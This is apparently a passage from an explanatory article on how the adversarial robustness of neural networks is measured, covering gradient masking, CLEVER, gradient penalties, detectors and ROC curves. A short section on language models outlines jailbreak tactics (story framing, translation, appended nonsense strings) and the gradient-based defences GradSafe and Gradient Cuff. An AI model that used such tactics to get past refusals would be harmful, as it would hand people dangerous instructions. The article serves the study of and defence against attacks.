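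Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, to find out how common the problem was. The developers claimed that all nine withstood white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the limits that the developers had set for the attacker. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their claimed robustness.

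The paper lists five warning signs.

- **A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.** The iterative attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably become stuck.
- **A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.** The white-box attacker has strictly more information, so the gradients must be getting in the way.
- **An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds on fewer than 100% of images.** With no limit, the attacker could replace the image with one from another class.
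- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.** Random changes are a very inefficient way to search, so they should not win.
- **A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.** A larger budget contains all the perturbations of the smaller one and more.

Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat a model without them as free of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample in parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network. It had shown none of the five signs when its developers tested it.

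Popovic and colleagues added the noise to a network adversarially trained on 100 classes of ImageNet, then attacked it with ten gradient steps at a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with it. When they repeated the attack on the noisy network, averaging the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, robust accuracy fell to 44.50%. This was lower than without the noise, so the noise had made the network easier to fool. Four other versions of the defence gave the same result, and a second network, trained on all 1,000 classes, showed smaller changes in the same direction.

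### CLEVER: sampling gradients throughout a neighbourhood

If a gradient at one point can mislead, an obvious response is to measure many more. CLEVER, short for Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, looks for the steepest slope in a whole region around the image. It starts from a valid bound. Let $g=Z_{k_0}-Z_k$ be the gap between the logits of the predicted class and a rival class. Let $L$ be the largest value of $\|\nabla g\|_q$ anywhere within a distance $R$ of the image $x_0$, where ℓq is the dual norm of the ℓp norm that limits the attacker. A perturbation $\delta$ inside that region can lower the gap by at most $L\|\delta\|_p$, so the rival can't overtake the predicted class as long as

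$$\|\delta\|_p<\min\!\left(\frac{g(x_0)}{L},\,R\right).$$

The bound can't exceed $R$ because $L$ only covers slopes inside the region. In the curved example, $g(x)=1-25x^2$, the steepest slope within a distance $R$ is $50R$. With $R=0.2$, $L$ is 10 and the bound is 0.1, half the true distance. With $R=1$, $L$ is 50 and the bound falls to 0.02. With $R=0.05$, dividing the gap by $L$ gives 0.4, twice the true distance, but the cap reduces the bound to 0.05. The bound is always valid, but it may be much too cautious if $R$ is badly chosen.

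Finding the exact $L$ for a network is impractical, so *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced CLEVER, estimates it as follows.

1. Draw a batch of random points within distance $R$ of the image.
2. Compute $\|\nabla g\|_q$ at each point by backpropagation and keep the largest value in the batch.
3. Repeat for many batches, which gives a list of maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the list. This distribution has a finite upper end, and the fitted position of that end is the estimate of $L$.
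5. Divide the gap at the original image by this estimate, and cap the result at $R$.
6. For an untargeted attack, repeat with every rival class and keep the lowest score.

Step 4 relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three families of distributions. Only the reverse Weibull family has an upper limit, so the fit can place $L$ above every value in the sample. In one experiment, the developers used 200 batches of 1,024 points, or 204,800 gradients for each image and rival class, whereas local loss sensitivity uses one gradient per image.

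*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* presents CLEVER as the first score that requires no attack and applies to any neural network classifier. CLEVER's developers also reported that its estimates agreed well with the perturbation sizes that strong attacks found. Like CLEVER, a 1996 method used extreme value theory to estimate steepness, but it performed poorly on deep networks. Nicolae and colleagues include CLEVER in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, still describes it as a way to estimate Lipschitz constants.

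Later figures from the same group give an idea of how tight the estimates are. On a 121-layer ImageNet network, the average CLEVER score with a randomly chosen rival class was 0.356, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average perturbation of 0.528. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 0.049 and 0.264. The score is thus about two thirds of the attack distance on the first network and less than a fifth on the second. Both results are consistent with CLEVER being a lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation, but neither proves it, because the attack gives only an upper bound.

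### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow argued that this kind of estimate breaks down exactly where attacks do. He starts with an ordinary undefended network $g$ and puts a staircase function in front of it, which rounds each pixel up to one of a fixed set of levels:

$$f(x)=g(h(x)),\qquad h(x)=\frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c}$$

With $c=255$, the levels are those of an 8-bit image, so an image stored in that format passes through unchanged, and every 8-bit adversarial example for $g$ is also one for $f$. But the staircase is flat between jumps, and a randomly chosen point almost never falls on a jump, so the gradient is zero at every point CLEVER samples. The estimated $L$ is then zero, so dividing the margin by $L$ gives infinity, which the cap reduces to $R$. The undefended network therefore gets the highest possible score.

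CLEVER's theory requires the function to be Lipschitz continuous, which rules out jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. The new function meets the requirement, and he can make the ramps so narrow that a finite sample will almost certainly miss them. The more pixels there are, the narrower the ramps must be. With 784 pixels, 204,800 sampled points and ramps that take up one ten-billionth of each step, the chance that the sample includes any non-zero derivative is about 1.6%.

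Ordinary 32-bit numbers can't represent ramps that narrow over most of the pixel range, which supports his other argument. A computer rounds every calculation, so any function it evaluates either stays constant or moves in jumps, and the conditions of the theory never strictly hold. This is usually harmless, but if units inside a network saturate, meaning they sit so close to their maximum or minimum that their gradient rounds to zero, CLEVER fails as it does on the staircase. Someone who gets a high score can't tell whether the model is robust or the estimate has failed.

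### The reply and the second-order version

Weng and colleagues answered that the concerns "can be safely eliminated". CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax, the problem in defensive distillation, doesn't affect it. It samples points throughout a region, so some are likely to fall outside a flat spot around the image. For components such as the staircase, they use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues had developed to attack defences. The model runs forward as usual, but in the backward pass a smooth function replaces the component that has no useful derivative. The staircase barely changes the image, so the replacement can be the identity function, which has a slope of 1.

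They tested this on the 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 images and two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients. One was JPEG compression, and the other reduced each colour from eight bits to three, which is a staircase function with eight levels. The average score against the runner-up class was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.115 with JPEG compression and 0.102 with fewer bits, so masking no longer raised the score when BPDA was used. The authors say that the preprocessing doesn't improve the model's intrinsic robustness.

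The same paper introduces a version of CLEVER that takes curvature into account. It uses the slope $b=\|\nabla g(x_0)\|_2$ at the image itself and the largest curvature $a$ within the region, measured by the norm of the matrix of second derivatives. For a gap of $\gamma=g(x_0)$, the bound is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}}{a},\,R\right).$$

For $g(x)=1-25x^2$, the slope at the image is 0, the curvature is 50 everywhere and the gap is 1. The formula gives $\sqrt{100}/50=0.2$, the exact distance to the boundary, as long as $R$ is at least 0.2.

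On real networks the improvement is uneven. Weng and colleagues compared the two versions on the small CIFAR-10 network. The second-order score was higher, and so potentially tighter, on 82% of images when the rival was the runner-up class, but on only 24% when they chose the rival at random. The formula also requires activation functions with second derivatives everywhere, which excludes the very common ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero). This version is also an estimate, because the largest curvature again comes from random samples.

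### What survives of CLEVER

The reply deals well with the two cases it addresses. Multiplying the logits by 10 multiplies both the gap and $L$ by 10, so CLEVER doesn't change, while local loss sensitivity can fall by a factor of millions. In the second case, someone who knows that a model rounds its inputs can replace that step and get a sensible score.

But this requires knowing which component causes the masking and having a good replacement for it. Weng and colleagues acknowledge the first condition when they describe CLEVER as a white-box tool for people who design networks. Goodfellow was concerned about a user who runs the standard software, gets a high score and has no reason to doubt it. Nothing in the reply would warn that user. Using logits also doesn't help when the saturated units are inside the network, because the gradient of the logits still passes through them.

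The reply doesn't answer the main objection, that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. This objection applies even without masking. If the steepest part of the margin takes up a millionth of the sampled region, a sample of 204,800 points misses it about 81% of the time. The fitted distribution can extend beyond the largest slope in the sample, but only by extrapolating from the sampled slopes, so it can't reflect a narrow, much steeper area that the sample missed.

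CLEVER is therefore more informative than the gradient at a single point, though it takes much more computation, and it can help to compare models without gradient masking. It doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. Weng and colleagues note that an exact proof could take hours for a single input, even on a network of a few hundred neurons.

### Checks that expose a misleading gradient score

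One check is to divide the gap between the top two logits by the norm of the gap's gradient, which gives a ratio that doesn't depend on scale. Computing this gradient takes about as much computation as computing the gradient of the loss. In the logistic example, the ratio is 0.4 in all three rows of the table. If loss sensitivity and this ratio rank two models in opposite orders, the models' confidence may explain the difference.

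Checking individual gradients before averaging them also helps. In the distilled CIFAR-10 network, 79% were below $10^{-40}$, which is a sign of a numerical problem rather than a smooth model. Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic shows whether rounding produced any zero gradients. If the model contains randomness, running the same image several times shows how much the gradient varies, and averaging over many runs gives a better estimate of the gradient.

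Recomputing the gradient at slightly noisy copies of each image, within the perturbation budget, tests for curvature. If the gradient norm is much larger at the copies than at the original image, the score was measured at an unusually flat spot.

Backpropagation can't reveal the overall slope of a staircase-shaped loss, because it returns a gradient of zero almost everywhere. An evaluator can instead estimate the slope by moving an MNIST image a distance $r$ in many random directions and measuring how much the loss changes. If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the root-mean-square change, divided by $r$ and multiplied by $\sqrt{784}=28$, approximates the gradient norm. With $r=1$, a typical pixel moves by about nine of the 255 levels, far enough to cross several steps of the staircase. If backpropagation gives a norm of zero and this method gives 0.6, the model's gradients are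 masked. The method needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works when the evaluator can't see inside the model.

The remaining checks use attacks, so they lose the main advantage of a gradient score, but they test the score directly. The five warning signs are a good start, as are averaged gradients for any model that contains randomness. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* recommends two more tests, a strong attack on the logits and a transfer test. In the transfer test, the evaluator creates adversarial examples on an undefended model and tries them on the defended one. Examples that only just fool the first model often fail on the second, so the evaluator raises κ, the confidence setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack, until the first model misclassifies them with high confidence.

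On MNIST, nearly all adversarial examples transferred between two ordinary networks at κ = 20, and all of them transferred to a distilled network at κ = 40. The transfer test doesn't use the defended model's gradients, so gradient masking can't interfere with it.

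## How well the two scores predict attack success

People report robustness scores because they should indicate how often attacks will succeed. The direct test is to measure both on the same models. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) is the largest such comparison and covers 1,344 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks vary in eight settings, including architecture, training method, batch size and use of extra data. Some were trained ordinarily, and the rest with one of three kinds of adversarial training.

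Kim and colleagues used a ten-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack with the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each step changes the image using the sign of the gradient, then moves it back inside the budget. They compared the results with 17 measures, including the average norm of the input gradient, which is close to local loss sensitivity.

Their statistic is Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that the two quantities rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the two rankings always agree, −1 means they always disagree, and 0.5 means they agree on 75% of pairs.

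| Measure, averaged over training images | Requires an attack | τ with robust accuracy on test images | τ with the generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient norm | No | −0.17 | −0.42 |
| Input gradient norm at attacked images | Yes | −0.38 | −0.34 |
| Largest change in output per unit of input change | Yes | −0.40 | −0.23 |
| Boundary thickness | Yes | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Loss on attacked images | Yes | −0.58 | −0.78 |
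| Probability margin on attacked images | Yes | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The correlation of −0.17 is weak, though it has the expected sign, since a smaller gradient should mean a more robust model. Ignoring ties, the model with the smaller gradient was more robust in about 59% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A linear regression on the gradient norm explained only 9% of the variation in robust accuracy. The best predictors in the table require running an attack, and avoiding that is most of the reason for using a gradient score.

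### A different target

Kim and colleagues nevertheless single out the input gradient norm as one of their most reliable predictors of the robust generalization gap, which is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images. Some of their networks withstood the attack on every training image, but none exceeded 65% robust accuracy on the test images.

The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images is useful for studying overfitting, but it doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. A network with 20% robust accuracy on both sets has no gap, yet an attacker still defeats it on four out of five test images.

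A τ of −0.42 means that networks with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps. A likely reason is that a network that has memorised its training images has a low loss on them, and therefore a small gradient, but loses much of its robustness on new images. Among networks with a fairly low loss on attacked training images, the correlation strengthened to −0.63. Kim and colleagues conclude that a lower input gradient norm is not necessarily better.

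The comparison used training images for all its measures, so a score computed on test images, as Nicolae and colleagues' formula allows, might predict robust accuracy better than −0.17 suggests. The comparison also doesn't include empirical robustness. The most similar measure it includes is boundary thickness, which requires an ℓ2 attack on each image. Boundary thickness measures how much of the straight line from the original image to the altered one lies in a zone where the original class still leads, but by less than 0.75 in probability. Like empirical robustness as computed in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), it averages a distance over only the images on which the attack succeeded. Boundary thickness has a τ of 0.32 with robust accuracy, which means it puts 66% of pairs in the right order.

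Kim and colleagues used ten steps of PGD, which is a fairly weak attack. They estimated that AutoAttack would have taken at least a year on six graphics processors, so they ran it on only 30 models from *RobustBench*. The two attacks gave almost proportional gaps for 28 of them. This supports their results on the gap, but 30 models is a small check for a study of 1,344.

A model's measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of attack. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of an adversarially trained ImageNet network at a budget of 16/255. The network's robust accuracy was 45.7% under 30 steps of PGD but 12.5% under a 30-step attack on the logits. A score that perfectly predicted the PGD result would have overstated the network's robustness to the logit attack.

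Later work hasn't found a clearly better measure. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) proposes a new one but still describes finding a reliable metric as a challenge.

### Models that differ in only one respect

The gradient norm does better when the models being compared are almost the same. Kim and colleagues also computed τ within groups of networks that differed in a single setting, then averaged over the groups.

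| The only setting that differs | Average τ between gradient norm and robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attack steps during training (1 or 10) | −0.74 |
| Optimiser | −0.49 |
| Architecture | −0.40 |
| Batch size | −0.37 |
| Training method | −0.34 |
| Extra data | −0.30 |
| Data augmentation | −0.26 |
| Early stopping | −0.09 |

For seven of the eight settings, the average correlation is stronger than the −0.17 for all the networks together. When two networks differed only in the number of attack steps during training, the one with the smaller gradient was more robust about 87% of the time. But the correlations varied a lot between groups, with standard deviations from 0.39 to 0.76, so in many groups the correlation was close to zero or had the wrong sign.

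A trend can hold within every group and still disappear when the groups are pooled, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose three networks trained with method P have gradient norms of 10, 20 and 30 and robust accuracies of 50%, 45% and 40%. Three networks trained with method Q have norms of 40, 50 and 60 and accuracies of 65%, 60% and 55%. Within each method, networks with smaller gradients are more robust, so τ is −1. But every Q network has a larger gradient and a higher accuracy than every P network, so τ over all six is +0.2, a weak trend in the opposite direction.

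Such shifts can arise because the loss gradient depends on both a model's confidence and the slope of its margin. If two networks have similar margins and confidence, the one with the larger loss gradient probably has the steeper slope, and so the nearer boundary. But a different training method can change the margins, confidence and curvature all at once, so a difference in gradient could come from any of them.

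When Kim and colleagues held only the training method fixed and let the other seven settings vary, the average τ was −0.13, no better than for the whole collection.

Image size also has to match. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that networks for larger images are more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks, and the ℓ2 norm that ART computes does not always reflect this increase.

### Undefended and defended networks

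A gradient score separates ordinary networks from adversarially trained ones in some experiments. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba compared six public ImageNet models. Swin-B and Swin-L are two sizes of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. The gradient scores are ℓ1 norms averaged over 10,000 images, and the attack is AutoAttack at 4/255.

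| Model | Training | Gradient norm | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 3,013 | 0% |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 3,892 | 0% |
| Swin-L | Ordinary | 2,408 | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 56.8 | 35.0% |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 37.4 | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 33.7 | 59.6% |

The three defended models have gradients 50 to 100 times smaller than the undefended models, and their gradient norms rank them correctly by robust accuracy. But the gap between the two groups is so wide that almost any measure of smoothness would separate them, and a correct ranking of only three models could be luck. The undefended models differ in gradient norm by up to 60% but have the same robust accuracy at this budget.

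Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also compared images within each model, using ten steps of PGD. On the defended Swin-B, the average gradient norm was 11.0 on images that survived the attack and 75.9 on the rest. The model misclassified 23% of the images before any attack, and these make up more than half of the second group. Misclassified images usually have large gradients, as in the logistic example, so part of the gap reflects ordinary mistakes rather than vulnerability to the attack.

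The undefended ResNet-50 shows the opposite error. PGD failed on 0.25% of the images, and their average gradient norm was 0.03, far lower than for images that survived PGD on any defended model. AutoAttack then reduced the model's robust accuracy to zero. The gradients on these few images were probably too small to guide PGD.

Adversarial training doesn't always lower a network's gradient norm. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that adversarial training with a small budget left ordinary accuracy about the same on CIFAR-10 but significantly lowered the ℓ1 gradient norm. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), a paper on choosing training examples, found that adversarial training raised the average input gradient norm and left fewer examples with a low one. Confidence may explain the conflict, because adversarial training usually makes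 a network less certain about its training images than ordinary training does.

### Training with a gradient penalty

Correlations can't show whether a small gradient makes a model robust or merely accompanies robustness. A more direct experiment is to force the gradient down during training and then attack the model. The usual method adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x,y)\big\|_1$$

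This form comes from the linear estimate behind loss sensitivity. If λ equals the budget ε, the sum is the first-order estimate of the loss after the best ℓ∞ attack. Training on it therefore approximates adversarial training without constructing adversarial examples.

Minimising the penalty requires second derivatives, so the training algorithm runs backpropagation twice. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid the second pass by taking a small step along the gradient, measuring how much the loss changes and dividing by the step length.

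Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed a gradient penalty as a defence in 2017. Yu and colleagues re-implemented it and attacked three CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy under their 30-step attack on the logits, followed by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ImageNet results under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Network | Data | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 14.8% | 38.7% |
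| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 17.5% | 43.1% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 17.2% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | ImageNet | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-50 with GeLU | ImageNet | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| Swin-B | ImageNet | 51.6% | 56.1% |

Without a defence, all three CIFAR-10 networks scored 0%, so the penalty gave them some robustness, though less than half as much as adversarial training did. Under PGD, which follows the gradient of the loss, the networks with the penalty classified 16.0% to 18.7% of the images correctly, and the attack on the logits reduced this by less than 1.5 points. In the same paper, by contrast, a distilled CIFAR-10 network whose defence relied on masked gradients fell from 72.3% under PGD to 0% under the attack on the logits.

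The two ResNet-50 rows explain much of the difference between the older and newer results. ReLU has a kink at zero, so the slope of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. The training algorithm has to differentiate that slope, and the derivative doesn't capture the jumps. GeLU has a similar shape but is smooth. Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty and by only 1 point with adversarial training. The ReLU network trained with the penalty barely learned the task, with an ordinary accuracy of 17%.

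On Swin-B, the penalty came within 5 points of adversarial training and required five passes through the network per batch instead of eight. The gap was 0.4 points at a budget of 1/255 and 1.2 at 2/255, growing as expected, since the linear estimate becomes less accurate with larger perturbations. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested budgets up to 32/255 with 100 steps of PGD, and the gap stayed below 10 points.

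AutoAttack includes a black-box attack that doesn't need gradients, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain the penalty's success on Swin-B. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports a gain that did depend on the attack. A small CIFAR-10 network trained with reinforcement learning was much harder to fool with ℓ2 PGD than one given standard supervised training. With ℓ∞ PGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient, the advantage never exceeded 4 points.

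Lowering the gradient norm isn't the only way to make a model robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin-B so that its gradients lined up with the edges in each image, without penalizing their size. It reached 35.0% under AutoAttack. Two models with gradients of similar size could therefore differ in robustness because their gradients are concentrated in different parts of the image.

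### Training for the score

Loss sensitivity becomes less informative about a model once developers train it to have a small gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' most robust penalised Swin-B reached 52.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.1% for the adversarially trained one. Yet the adversarially trained model had a slightly higher average gradient, so ranking the two by loss sensitivity would have put them in the wrong order.

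Their histograms suggest why. The adversarially trained model has large gradients on most of the images it misclassifies, while the penalised model has small gradients on many of those it misclassifies. Those images already count as errors in robust accuracy, so flattening the loss around them improves the score without improving robust accuracy.

Suppose two models each misclassify 23% of images. Model A has a gradient norm of 10 on the images it classifies correctly and 80 on the ones it misclassifies, for an average of 26. Model B has norms of 15 and 40, for an average of 21. Model B gets the better score because its average is lower, but its loss is 50% steeper on the correctly classified images, which are the ones an attacker would want to change.

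Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018) found a larger reversal in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*. They trained the same MNIST network once with each of four methods and measured how steeply its outputs change, using a quantity based on the Jacobian, the table of each output's slope with respect to each pixel. They also calculated the share of test images for which they couldn't rule out an adversarial example within the budget.

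| Training | Jacobian measure | Images not proven safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.47 | 96.6% |
| Penalty on the size of the weights' effect | 12.49 | 97.5% |
| Penalty on the Jacobian | 2.75 | 71.7% |
| Penalty on the range of possible outputs | 7.75 | 12.6% |

The network trained with a penalty on the Jacobian has by far the smoothest outputs at the test images. The network trained with a penalty on the range of outputs has a Jacobian measure nearly three times as large, but less than a fifth as many unproven images. Wang and colleagues note that each method did best on the measure it trained for.

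The right-hand column isn't an attack success rate, because an image may be safe even if the calculation can't prove it. The output-range method also had an advantage because it trains with the same approximation that the proof uses. In this experiment, penalizing the Jacobian did little for provable robustness, but the two networks might have differed less under a real attack.

### Survival under attack

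*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Umeå University, surveys attacks and defences and concludes that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform against real attackers. Meyers instead proposes predicting failure from time and cost with the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic (TRASH). Survival time here is how long a system keeps working correctly under attack. The heuristic is meant for rejecting vulnerable designs early.

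Comparing attack time with training time matters because the defender has to train the network. If training takes ten hours and an attacker defeats the network in two seconds, the defender has used 18,000 times as much computing time as the attacker. A change that doubled the training time but only increased the attack time to 2.1 seconds would not be worthwhile, even if it raised robust accuracy a little.

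Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, has a standard way to handle failed attacks. If an attack runs for 60 seconds without success, the analysis records that the model survived for at least 60 seconds. ART's empirical robustness score leaves that input out.

Survival time depends on the attack and the hardware as well as the model. If a computer runs the network at half the speed, each step of the attack takes twice as long, so the model survives longer even though its boundary hasn't moved. A faster attack shortens the survival time. Predictions from survival times therefore apply to the attacks and hardware used to measure them, and a longer survival time doesn't by itself mean a larger Δ(x).

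### Turning a score into a grade

Someone who has to approve a model may prefer a grade to a number, and grades require thresholds. Yu and colleagues offer thresholds for their own score. To compute it, they search within the budget for the perturbation that changes the model's output probabilities most, measure that change as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and take its inverse. They rescale the logits first, so multiplying them all by a constant barely affects the score.

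For MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the paper calls a model "vulnerable" if its robust accuracy is below 30%, "fairly robust" from 30% to 60%, and "robust" from 60% upwards. These grades correspond to scores below 100, from 100 to 270, and above 270, though the thresholds are based on little data.

| MNIST network | Training | Score | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Ordinary | 73.4 | 0.7% |
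| Fully connected | Single-step adversarial | 80.4 | 4.4% |
| LeNet | Ordinary | 93.8 | 2.8% |
| LeNet | Single-step adversarial | 264.7 | 51.8% |
| Fully connected | Multi-step adversarial | 297.2 | 82.9% |
| LeNet | Multi-step adversarial | 958.4 | 92.3% |

No network scores between 93.8 and 264.7, and robust accuracy rises from 2.8% to 51.8% over that gap. Accuracy could reach 30% at any score within it, so a threshold of 200 would fit the data as well as 100 does. The middle grade is based on a single network. The upper threshold is better supported, because accuracy must reach 60% at a score between 264.7 and 297.2 if it rises steadily with the score.

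Yu and colleagues' distilled MNIST network scored 70.5, and its grade of "vulnerable" was correct. The network classified 97.1% of images correctly under PGD, but the attack on the logits fooled it on every image. The thresholds are meaningful only for MNIST, however. An undefended ImageNet network scored about 170,000. Yu and colleagues don't propose grades for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because the networks they had for those datasets weren't robust enough to fill the upper levels.

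Thresholds for the two ART scores would have the same problem. If a framework passed every model with an empirical robustness above 0.01, all four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' DeepFool results would pass and both ImageNet networks would fail, although none of the six had any defence. A threshold for loss sensitivity would be even easier to meet, since a developer can often lower the score on correctly classified images by scaling up the logits.

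A defensible threshold would have to be specific to one dataset, norm, preprocessing method and attack. Evaluators should choose it using one group of models, then check how many it misclassifies in a second group that includes models trained by other methods.

### Language models

Both scores assume that an attacker moves an input by a small, measurable amount. A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, so an attacker can't add a small number such as 0.01 to one. The model turns each token into a vector of numbers, so it has an input gradient with respect to those vectors. But a small step along the gradient usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any token.

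Attackers also have no reason to stay close to an original text. To get instructions for something dangerous, they can write a long story around the request, translate it or append a string of nonsense, so the distance from the plain request to the successful one is a poor measure of how hard the attack was. Their goal is usually different too: they want a harmful answer, and a free-form answer has no predicted class that can flip.

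Researchers have instead used gradients to judge individual prompts. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients in certain groups of weights. The method compares a new prompt's gradient with those of a few known harmful prompts and flags the prompt if the gradients point in similar directions. The comparison does not use the gradient's length, which is what loss sensitivity measures.

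*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) is closer to loss sensitivity. It samples several answers to a prompt and defines "refusal loss" as the share that aren't refusals. If more than half are refusals, it rejects the prompt. Otherwise it adds random noise to the token vectors, samples again and estimates how steeply the refusal loss changes. It rejects the prompt if the slope is above a threshold, because harmful prompts tend to have steeper slopes. *Gradient Cuff* uses the slope at one prompt to decide whether to answer it, whereas loss sensitivity averages the slope over many inputs to score a model.

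The meaning of "adversarial robustness" has changed as models have changed. IBM, whose researchers created ART, now uses the term for a metric of how well a language model refuses attack prompts. This metric is closer to an attack success rate than to either of the older scores, and it depends on the prompts in the test. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so reports should also give the share of harmless requests the model refuses.

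## Detection rate: what share of attacks a defence flags

A detector can flag inputs that look adversarial, so that the system can reject them or pass them to a person. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags.

### How a detector works

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. The score can come from the input itself, the model's output, or the model's activations, which are the values its neurons produce as it processes the input.

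*RAID* (Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2020) detects attacks from the model's activations. An attack has to change some activations to change the model's answer, so *RAID* trains a second classifier to tell the activations produced by adversarial inputs from those produced by normal ones.

1. Run ordinary images through the network and record every neuron's activation.
2. Attack the same images and record the activations again.
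3. Drop the neurons whose average activation barely changes, and pick some of the others at random.
4. Train a simple classifier on the activations of these neurons, with each image labelled as ordinary or adversarial.

*Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (Sterneck, Moitra and Panda, 2021) attaches a small detector to a single layer, chosen by measuring how much attacks change each layer's activations. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) proposes two detectors. One of them breaks the image down into coarse and fine patterns and looks for an unusual mixture, so it doesn't need the network.

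These three detectors learn from examples of attacks, so they may miss attacks unlike those examples. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building a detector from ordinary images only. The detector combines two signals.

- **Reconstruction.** Small auxiliary networks try to work out the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. They learn to do this on ordinary images, so large errors, especially errors concentrated in a few layers, suggest an attack.
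- **Stability.** The detector alters the image slightly, in ways that leave the answers for ordinary images almost unchanged. It then measures how much the output moves compared with the activations.

The detector ranks each signal against its values on ordinary images and converts the rank to a standard normal scale, where 0 is the median and 1.96 marks the top 2.5%. It then squares the two converted values and adds them to get the score, so an image at 1.96 on both signals scores 7.7. A detector with a threshold of 6.0 would flag this image. If the signals were independent, it would also flag 5% of ordinary images.

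### False positives and the threshold

The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly flags. A detection rate is uninformative without it, because a detector can reach any detection rate by flagging more inputs. For example, a detector that flags 95% of inputs at random detects about 95% of attacks.

Suppose four adversarial images score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and four ordinary images score 5, 4, 2 and 1. Flagging images that score above 5.5 gives a detection rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 0%. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 raises the detection rate to 100% and the false positive rate to 50%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold.

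The area under this curve (AUC) summarises it in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. In the example, the adversarial input scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Two detectors with the same AUC can flag very different shares of attacks at the threshold used in practice. Suppose detector A scores 90% of attacks above every ordinary input but scores the other 10% no differently from ordinary inputs. Detector B scores every attack above 95% of ordinary inputs but below the other 5%. Both have an AUC of 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 1%, A flags about 90% of attacks and B flags none. In comparing published detectors, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022)
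focuses on those reported with more than an AUC, because Tramèr could not derive a useful bound on robustness from the AUC alone.

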